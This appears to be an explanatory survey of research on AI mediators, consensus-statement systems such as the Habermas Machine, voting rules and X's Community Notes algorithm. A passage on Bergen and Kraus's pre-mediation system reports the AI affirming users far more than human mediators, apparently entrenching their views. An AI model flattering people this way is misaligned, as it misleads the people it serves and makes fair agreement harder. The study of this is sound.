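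These conversations must stay private, or people will not speak freely. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* therefore advises mediators to use only secure AI systems whose makers guarantee not to train other models on confidential data. Privacy also prevents one side from using the other's secrets to demand more. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over a price, sometimes telling them only whether a worthwhile deal existed and sometimes both sides' exact figures. With exact figures, a score for reaching balanced agreements fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 but rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. The paper also mentions an arrangement in which only a mediator receives the exact figures and uses them to construct a deal. This keeps each side's figures from the other, but a party can still gain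 by giving the mediator false ones.

The mediator then looks for trades. Seventeen of the 21 professionals use open-ended questions to find out why people want what they are asking for. One recalled a textbook story about two people who want the same orange. Asking what it is for reveals that one wants the flesh and the other the rind, so they can do better than cutting it in half. Ranking demands can help when a buyer gives more points to a refund than to a review, but it would not have helped here because both people had asked for the same thing.

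Mediators then combine the issues into a package, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review. They also check whether the package is realistic, for instance by asking a party in private whether they could pay the amount. Many mediators wait for the parties to exchange offers before making a proposal, but Adri makes a non-binding one straight after the private chats, so that the parties don't have to decide who makes the first offer.

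Each side can see how the other votes on Adri's proposals, although the reasons they give Adri stay private. Mediators usually keep such votes secret, and revealing them may make honest voting risky. If the seller accepts a half refund and the buyer rejects it, the buyer learns that the seller would pay at least half and can push for more. A cautious seller might therefore reject a deal they would have been happy to accept.

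Mediators also try to keep people calm enough to consider an offer. One told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that she aims to set the mood of the room instead of reacting to it. Another wanted an AI tool that could rewrite an insult about a missed school pick-up as a brief, friendly question about who was collecting the child.

Finally, mediators leave the decision to the parties, although those who handle business disputes and small claims tend to be more directive. The right to refuse protects a party from a mediator who has misunderstood them or believed the other side's lies. It is also one of the four requirements that can't all be met at once. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work showing that a procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy if some people must take part even when they expect to lose.

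### An AI mediator in a heated dispute

Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could do this work in the dispute over the basketball jersey. Each of 164 people played the seller once, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The 50 human mediators were novices recruited online. GPT-4o always played the buyer, with the same priorities, while the sellers set their own by dividing up 100 points.

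The AI mediator consisted of two models. After every message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. The human and AI mediators had the same basic instructions. They were to let the parties settle the matter themselves if possible, and to step in if the parties became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other or made impossible demands. Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points. The human mediators earned a larger bonus for deals that achieved more of the possible joint gains.

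As in KODIS, the researchers measured the room for trades by integrative potential (IP), whose formula is:

IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (‖**b**‖ ‖**s**‖)

Here **b** and **s** are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their points on each issue. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared points. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 14 to keeping their own review up, 16 to removing the seller's review and 13 to an apology. A seller with the average priorities gives an IP of only about 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. A seller who gave 10 points to the refund, 60 to removing the buyer's review and 15 to each of the other issues would raise the IP to about 0.54.

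| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 26 (47%) | 29 (58%) | 32 (54%) |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

The mediators differed most clearly in what they suggested. A mediator could step in after each message from the buyer or seller, and the AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of these opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the humans (p < .001). Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute, it suggested that the buyer could either return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, or keep it for a partial refund while both sides updated their reviews. In their examples, the human mediators mostly told the parties that both would have to compromise.

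The sellers also became calmer after the AI stepped in. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message, and the sellers' average score for anger, fear and sadness combined fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The score did not fall significantly with human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. The three conditions differed significantly (p = .01). However, GPT-4.1's ratings matched those of human readers only moderately for anger (a correlation of .58) and hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear (.03). The finding is therefore stronger evidence about anger than about negative emotion in general, and for anger alone the difference between conditions was not quite significant (p = .07).

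The evidence that the AI created more value is weaker. Hale and Gratch tested whether its advantage over the human mediators grew with the dispute's integrative potential. It did for the seller's points (p = .04), but the pattern was not significant for the buyer's points (p = .16). The result for joint points, the sum of both sides' scores, just missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .056).

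This test compared the AI only with novice human mediators, so it does not show whether the parties created more value with the AI than they would have without a mediator. It also counted a walkout as zero points for both sides, so higher joint points could come from better deals, fewer walkouts, or both.

Impasse rates did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .53). The gap between the AI mediator and no mediator was about 7 percentage points, but with so few disputes the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way. The AI could have prevented an impasse in as many as a quarter of disputes, or made impasses somewhat more common.

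The experiment gave the mediators the parties' priorities. The sellers had little reason to lie about these, because their bonus depended on the same statement of priorities. The experiment therefore tests whether a mediator that knows what people want can help them reach a deal, not whether it can get them to reveal what they want. Even honest answers were somewhat unreliable. When the sellers stated their priorities again afterwards, the average correlation with their first answers was only .58.

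The buyer was also a language model, which may have responded to another model's suggestions differently than a person would. Hale and Gratch list this as a limitation, along with the use of novice mediators and text chat. They also note they have not shown that calmer emotions or more suggestions caused the higher joint gains.

### Learning what one person wants

An AI mediator that isn't told people's priorities could begin by talking to each person alone. Mediators call this pre-mediation, and many skip it to save time and money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61 per cent skipped them in family cases.

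The AI system that Bergen and Kraus built for these conversations has four modules, all based on GPT-4o. One talks to the user, another estimates the user's priorities and attitudes, a third checks each message before the user sees it, and the fourth writes a summary for a human mediator. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to professional human mediators, for eight to ten minutes each. The AI had no information about what the roommates wanted.

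The students answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

| Average rating | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 | 3.47* | 3.09 | 3.73* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 | 4.07* | 3.18 | 3.91* |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 3.82* |
| Readiness to stay true to their principles | 3.60 | 4.07* | 4.09 | 4.27 |

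*\* Statistically significant change.*

Trust and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. Neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates' point of view, which is a main purpose of pre-mediation. The groups were too small to show that the AI was as good as the professionals, and the students rated only how prepared they felt.

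The AI worked out what the students wanted more accurately than the human mediators did, with a root mean square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This is encouraging for a mediator that has to discover people's priorities for itself, but the students had no reason to hide theirs, because nobody was going to use their answers to propose a deal that they would have to live with.

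The AI also agreed with the students too readily. It affirmed what they said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points on average, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign that the students were becoming entrenched, which would make a trade harder because trading requires people to give way on something.

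For the second study, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. They also made the checking module stricter. In the first study it had rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages, because each friendly message was acceptable alone and the problem was their number. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the increase in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer significant. The two studies had different students, so comparing them can't prove that the new instructions caused these changes.

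In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain of a similar problem. They find that clients who consult AI about their cases often develop unrealistic expectations, which makes settlement harder. These are anecdotes, but they fit the concern that an agreeable AI can leave each side more convinced that it is right.

No negotiation followed either of Bergen and Kraus's studies, so the studies can't show whether the preparation leads to better deals. An AI that talks to only one person can't identify trades that depend on what the others want. Bergen and Kraus plan to run the system for all parties to a dispute at once and give the reports to a human mediator, who could look for trades.

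### Closer to real disputes

A stronger test would compare an AI with trained mediators in live disputes between people who could gain by hiding what they want. No one appears to have run such a test yet, though several studies cover parts of it.

Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, gave GPT recorded disputes about a jersey and asked when it would intervene. It would have intervened more often in disputes that ended in impasse or in which the parties were frustrated. Outside raters judged its messages more likely to lead to a resolution than those of novice human mediators, but the disputants never saw them, so the study could not test whether the messages worked.

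Hale and Gratch also describe an earlier study with two human disputants and a human mediator. Mediators whose behaviour was closer to what a language model would have suggested achieved better outcomes. This study avoids the problem of an AI buyer, but the model did not mediate. Better mediators may also have just made choices that the model would have made.

Simulations let researchers vary the type of dispute and the mediator's skill without involving real people. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from real legal disputes, with language models playing the parties. They observed surface-level consensus, where parties appear to agree without settling their underlying differences. If the same happens with people, a mediator's agreement rate will overstate the share of disputes it has resolved.

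AI mediation is not yet the norm, according to *AI Mediation* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, but some systems already handle real disputes. One of these, Adri, is meant for cases such as withheld deposits and missing refunds, where a human mediator would often cost more than the claim is worth. Its first version was fully automatic, but many testers said they would be more comfortable with a human involved. In the version released in January 2026, a human mediator can read everything, including the private chats, and step in at any time. This may reassure the parties, but they also have to trust another person with their secrets. Mediation Magazine reported that the pilot programmes were only beginning to produce data.

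The Australian service amica uses AI to help separating couples agree on property and parenting. It has helped more than 17,000 couples since 2020, according to an opinion column by the lawyer Jason Ward in CBA National Magazine, *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026). The figure shows that people will use such a service, but not how many couples would have reached an agreement without it, or whether either partner gave up more than they would have if both had been open about what they wanted.

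## How can AI find a statement that a divided group will accept?

Citizens' assemblies, political parties and residents' associations often have to agree on a written statement, which can be worded in endless ways, whereas a buyer and a seller can usually list the issues between them. Language models are useful for finding a wording because they can quickly write many versions and estimate how each member of the group would respond.

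The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Like a human mediator who holds caucuses, the system deals with each person in private, and the members of the group never talk to each other.

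### How the Habermas Machine works

A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the statement that wins this simulated election.
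5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners. The members rank these themselves, and a real election selects one.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement. The first model uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the group selects a revised statement in the same way.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Accounts of the system differ on the number of candidate statements. The 2024 experiments used 16 in each simulated election, so four elections drew on 64. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the developers, gives 32 only as an example.

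Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. Sometimes there is no such statement, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method then rates chains of these victories by their narrowest win. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The developers chose this method because identical statements do not split the vote, which matters when a model writes many similar ones.

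The method uses only the order in which people rank the statements, so it does not have to decide whether one person's scores matter as much as another's. An earlier version combined scores, with a choice of rules ranging from utilitarian to egalitarian. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that scores also give people a reason to exaggerate how much they like or dislike a statement.

According to the same paper, the simulated election, which uses predicted rankings, contributed more than any other part of the system to people's support for the statements. But the predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. If the second model misinterprets someone's non-standard English, for example, that person's simulated vote goes to the wrong statement. The developers suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

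### What the 2024 experiments found

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write statements for the others, with a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's in 56 per cent of comparisons. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's averaged 126 words and the humans' 105).

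This lead is modest. The human mediators had received instructions but were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly. Tessler and colleagues consider speed the more important advantage, since the system takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

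The critiques made the statements more popular. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants altogether, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured the revised statement only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system did not use them when it wrote some of the new statements. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

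The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first of the three sets of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this change. In 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement stayed about the same. But when a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, its views converged by a similar amount, so the procedure may explain the change more than the AI does. The researchers measured opinions at the end of the session, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted.

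They then repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This virtual citizens' assembly met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Agreement rose again, and there was some evidence that opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction on five of the questions, though views on Brexit did not change. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

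To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used a model that turns text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. That weight rose to 36 per cent in the revised statements, probably because they used their critiques to object. Participants' own views moved more often towards the majority, whose side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, than towards the minority, whose side grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

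None of these groups had more than five members. For larger groups, the 2026 paper suggests working in stages. With 1,000 residents, the system could look for common ground within each of 100 tables of ten, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statements at each stage. However, a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter per table and could disappear before the second stage. The developers also warn that seeking the approval of very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

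### When the majority's favourite is the minority's last choice

Minorities had extra weight on average, but this does not guarantee that the minority in any particular group had it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method can let even a small majority override the minority.

Suppose ten neighbours want to issue a statement about traffic on their street, and a model has written ten candidates. Statement A calls for a complete ban on cars, and statement B calls for a ban at weekends, with exceptions for deliveries and disabled drivers. Seven neighbours like A best and B second, while the other three like B best and A least. The Schulze method selects A because a majority prefers it to every other statement, even though three neighbours think it is the worst of the ten.

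Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. This standard gives each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 70 per cent of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

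The three neighbours prefer nine of the ten statements, or 90 per cent, to A, so they can block A. The other seven voters cannot block B. Because they are 70 per cent of the voters, they would need to prefer more than 30 per cent of the statements to B, and they prefer only A to it. No other group can block B either, so B is in the core.

The veto is weaker than the right to refuse a deal. One neighbour alone could not block even their least favourite statement, because they would have to prefer more than 90 per cent of the statements to it, and they prefer only nine out of ten, which is exactly 90 per cent.

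### Finding a statement that nobody can block

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of alternatives by how often the model would produce one of them. They also add an allowance, ε, which makes blocking a little harder. A group *T* out of *n* voters can block a statement if every member prefers all the alternatives in a set *S* to it, and

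μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

where μ(*S*) is the probability that the model's next statement will belong to *S*. The allowance is necessary because with infinitely many alternatives there may always be another statement that everyone likes slightly better, and then the core without an allowance would be empty.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest allowance at which nobody can block it. If the neighbours' model is equally likely to write each of its ten statements, the critical ε is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for A and 0 for B. A lower critical ε means the statement is better common ground.

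To find a good statement, the model first writes a batch of candidates. The system then picks a voter at random, asks which remaining statement that voter likes least, and removes that statement. It repeats this step, sometimes picking the same voter again, until one statement is left.

With the ten neighbours, this takes nine picks. Once one of A's three opponents is picked, A is eliminated, and B is then everyone's favourite and survives to the end. A wins only if all nine picks are of the seven neighbours who like it. The probability of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, so the procedure selects B about 96 per cent of the time.

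Chooi and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a statement within the allowance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of statements and the number of questions to voters are both of order

(1/ε²) log(1/(εδ))

The number of statements does not depend on the number of voters, but it grows quickly as the allowance shrinks. For an allowance of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the paper's formula gives about 10,800 statements. Nobody could pick their least favourite from a list that long. The procedure can ask people to compare two statements at a time instead, but this would take about 58 million comparisons. A model would have to predict most of the answers, as in the Habermas Machine, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the predictions were.

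No other procedure can do much better in the worst case. Suppose a model writes only two statements, and half the voters prefer each one. Only the statement that the model writes slightly more often is in the core. Identifying it is like testing whether a coin is slightly biased, and the number of tosses needed grows with 1/ε².

In this example, the voters are evenly split, so the model's writing habits determine the outcome, and whoever chooses the model has some power over the result. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having the model write each statement from the point of view of a randomly chosen voter.

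A suitable model can also protect people from rare but offensive statements. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, because the method treats the 99 neutral statements as a single rival. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99 statements.

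### How the voting rules did in simulations

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated voters. For each topic, GPT-5 mini wrote 100 statements from the points of view of 100 invented people, then ranked all the statements as each person might. The researchers gave each rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, but calculated the critical ε of the statement it chose using all 100 of each.

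| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |
| New statement by a GPT model that sees the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0038 |

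Veto by consumption, which is closely related to the procedure described above, did best on every topic. The Borda count, which gives each statement points according to its place in each ranking, came second among the voting rules and is easier to explain to voters. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random.

The Schulze method's figures were many times higher than the veto rule's, but still small. A critical ε of 0.0108 means that leaving about one voter in a hundred out of each group would be enough to stop any group from blocking the statement. The method can override a large minority, as it does with the ten neighbours, but it seldom did so here. Real groups may be more sharply divided than people invented by a single language model.

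The GPT model did well when it wrote its own compromise for a mixed population. When all the voters were conservatives, its statements were much worse, and on some measures worse than a random choice. Giving it descriptions of the voters helped, but the average critical ε was still about ten times the veto rule's. A model may predict reasonably well what the general public would accept but still predict poorly for a particular group.

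### Several statements instead of one

A group that can't agree on one statement could publish several. Generative social choice, a framework by Sara Fish and colleagues that also combines a language model with voting theory, looks for a small set of statements that represents the population proportionally. A large enough subgroup with a shared view should then find a statement in the set that expresses it.

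If the ten neighbours published two statements, one could call for a complete ban and the other for a weekend ban. Chooi and colleagues point out that this protects minorities without requiring any single statement to be common ground. It is also harder for the model, which has to find the statement that scores highest on some measure of the voters' preferences instead of just writing another candidate. A council learns more about what residents think from a set of statements, but it still has to decide whether to close the street.

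### Sending an AI representative

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to write, read and rank. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where each user's AI agent takes part on their behalf. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. (Agents that trade or make bookings for their users raise further problems, because their users compete for money, goods or time.)

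An agent first interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows the user's views well enough. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements, and can add one of its own if an important position is missing. The Schulze method then selects the winning statement.

Deliberations have no fixed end. When someone adds a statement, the site recalculates the winner, placing the new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revise their rankings. Users can edit anything their agents have written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to have misrepresented them.

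Low and colleagues found that agents in the same deliberation wrote suspiciously similar opinions. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the average was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after the agent interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the agents often fall back on the underlying model's default response to a topic. However, only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions can still be accurate if the users agree.

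To test how well the site combined opinions, the researchers compared its winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the agents' opinions better than a statement a model wrote in one attempt. They also rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how easily a policymaker could act on it.

| Method | Representative (GPT judge) | Representative (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
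|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One attempt by a model | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One attempt, with an instruction to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

*The "representative" columns give the share of clear verdicts in which the statement beat the one-attempt version, which scores 50% by definition.*

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement must give up some representativeness to become more actionable. That is plausible, since naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to oppose. But the study relied on AI judges instead of asking users, and the judges disagreed. The GPT judge rated the specific statements much less representative than the ordinary ones, while the Claude judge rated them much more representative.

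Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Corrections usually updated the agent's file, which affects what it writes in future, but did not change what it had already written in other deliberations. An active agent can therefore repeat a mistake in many places before its user notices.

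Habermolt's agents write and vote but do not argue with each other, and more discussion between models would not necessarily help. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several separate answers did about six times as well as the best procedure for having models deliberate. That benchmark did not involve representing people, so it shows only that discussion among models does not always improve results.

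### Is agreement the right aim?

Several critics argue that the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement such a system produces and whether it includes everyone on moral terms. In Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. On this view, deliberation should let people exchange reasons freely and decide for themselves, and a system that searches for the most popular wording may get in the way.

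Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes the related objection that the procedure narrows what counts as politics and leaves people with a secondary role. Participants write and rate opinions alone, and the machine brings those opinions together. The developers also had a language model generate the questions, then removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. Politics often involves discovering a conflict, organising around it and changing what is up for discussion, and a participant in a 15-minute round can do none of these.

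The developers reply in their 2026 paper that common ground can fall short of full agreement. They define it as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would set the agenda for a later debate or vote. They also say that the system's statements are proposals for people to criticise and reject, not binding policies. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise notes that a different prompt could make the system highlight areas of disagreement.

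This answers part of the objection. A clear account of a disagreement can be valuable, and the same technology could write one. But the system the developers tested selects the statement it predicts people will rank highest, so it picks an honest description of a conflict only if it predicts people will prefer that to a vaguer statement that hides the conflict. Changing the prompt would not change this selection rule. Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the unresolved conflict, and that people be able to trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge it. He has not yet tested this design.

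The experiments give some support to each side. In surveys, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which counts against the fear that the system forces people to agree. But the developers concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that without trust a policy may fail even if everyone said they supported it. Members of the group that read each other's opinions couldn't reply to each other, so that group was not a fair test of conversation.

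### Agreeing with a statement and gaining from a decision

Even a statement that everyone endorses may not lead to a positive-sum outcome. Suppose one of the ten neighbours runs a bakery and depends on customers who drive there at weekends. All ten candidate statements call for some limit on traffic, and the baker ranks the weekend ban first because the others would be worse for business. If the street closes at weekends, the other nine neighbours might gain 1 point each while the baker loses 4. The total rises by 5, but the baker would have been better off with no change.

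The rankings can't show this, because they compare the statements only with each other, not with the disagreement point. The proportional veto core has the same limitation, and one neighbour in ten could not have blocked the statement anyway. A simple improvement is to ask each person whether they prefer the winning statement to leaving things as they are. If the baker says no, the others could offer compensation or look for another plan.

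People can also misjudge how a decision will affect them. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so everyone in a group, including the baker, may support a weekend ban because they wrongly believe it will bring the bakery more customers. It also does not consult people outside the group. The citizens' assembly moved towards an easier asylum policy, but nobody asked asylum seekers what they wanted.

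In the 2024 experiments, no policy depended on the statements, so participants had little reason to mislead the system. If the council had promised to carry out the neighbours' statement, the neighbours could have gained by exaggerating, as the buyer and seller could with their mediator. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people being sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for research on detecting insincere opinions and rewarding honest ones.

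## How can a shared platform surface what opposed groups both find useful?

The ten neighbours could rank a short list of statements about traffic, but people on a social media platform write millions of posts on every subject, and the platform decides which ones each person sees. Most platforms rank posts by engagement, putting first those they expect to attract the most clicks, comments and viewing time. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) point out in *Community Notes* that this tends to favour politically divisive posts, because hostile reactions count too. A majority vote would not reward anger like this, but the larger political group could always outvote the smaller one.

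Bridging is meant to avoid both problems by selecting content that people who usually disagree all rate well. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters with different views find it helpful. The system began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. A good note benefits readers on both sides, though not necessarily the author of the post.

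### How the algorithm detects agreement

Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model that predicts the rating rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global mean, the average rating across all raters and notes.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
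- i_n is the note's intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are factors, which place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, so the model expects people to favour notes from their own side.

The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, without any data on the raters' politics. People who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the line, which in practice roughly matches the political left and right. In X's core model, a note can appear only if its intercept passes 0.40.

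Suppose 80 raters are on one side and 20 on the other. All 80 find a partisan note helpful, and none of the 20 do. Eighty per cent of each side find a second note helpful. Both notes have 80 per cent approval overall, so a majority vote doesn't distinguish between them.

We can simplify the arithmetic by setting the global mean and the raters' intercepts to zero, and giving everyone on the larger side a factor of +1 and everyone on the smaller side −1. The predicted rating is then i_n + f_n for the larger side and i_n − f_n for the smaller, and the best fit makes each prediction equal to that side's average rating. For the partisan note, the averages are 1 and 0, so i_n and f_n are both 0.5. For the shared note, both averages are 0.8, so i_n is 0.8 and f_n is 0.

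| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Approval among the 20 | 0% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's intercept | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The intercept in this example is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the size of each side makes no difference. With 99 raters on one side and one on the other, the partisan note's intercept would still be 0.5. (Under the proportional veto core, by contrast, a larger group has more power to block a statement.)

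These intercepts can't be compared with the threshold of 0.40, because the real model differs in two ways. Its global mean accounts for part of every rating, which leaves less for the note's intercept to explain. Fitting also uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that pulls intercepts and factors towards zero. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) rebuilt the model from X's published code, with penalty weights of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the penalty is heavier on intercepts, the model tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint unless the ratings clearly show otherwise.

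Regularisation also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to score well. As Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the penalty on a note's intercept stays the same however many ratings the note has, so a few good ratings may not be enough to overcome it. X's full system adds checks, such as excluding notes whose factors are too far from zero.

### What changed when X dropped majority voting

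X originally showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful. Under that rule, 85 raters on one side could have published a partisan note over the objections of 15 on the other. X switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

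Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps. A measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649, and their estimated factors clustered less tightly at the two ends of the line. But they also judged each other more harshly, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32 to 39 per cent. The same pattern appeared among people who took part in both periods, so newcomers can't explain all of it.

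Bertani and colleagues suggest that X's incentives may have encouraged the negative ratings. Volunteers can write notes only after their ratings have matched the eventual verdict on several notes, and spotting an obvious flaw in a bad note is quicker than checking the sources of a good one.

The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .155). The study was also observational. The number of contributors was growing and X was changing in other ways, so the new algorithm may not have caused the changes in behaviour.

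### Useful notes that never appear

By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9 per cent of the notes had reached the status X requires to show them. Another 4.0 per cent had the status "not helpful", and the remaining 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings.

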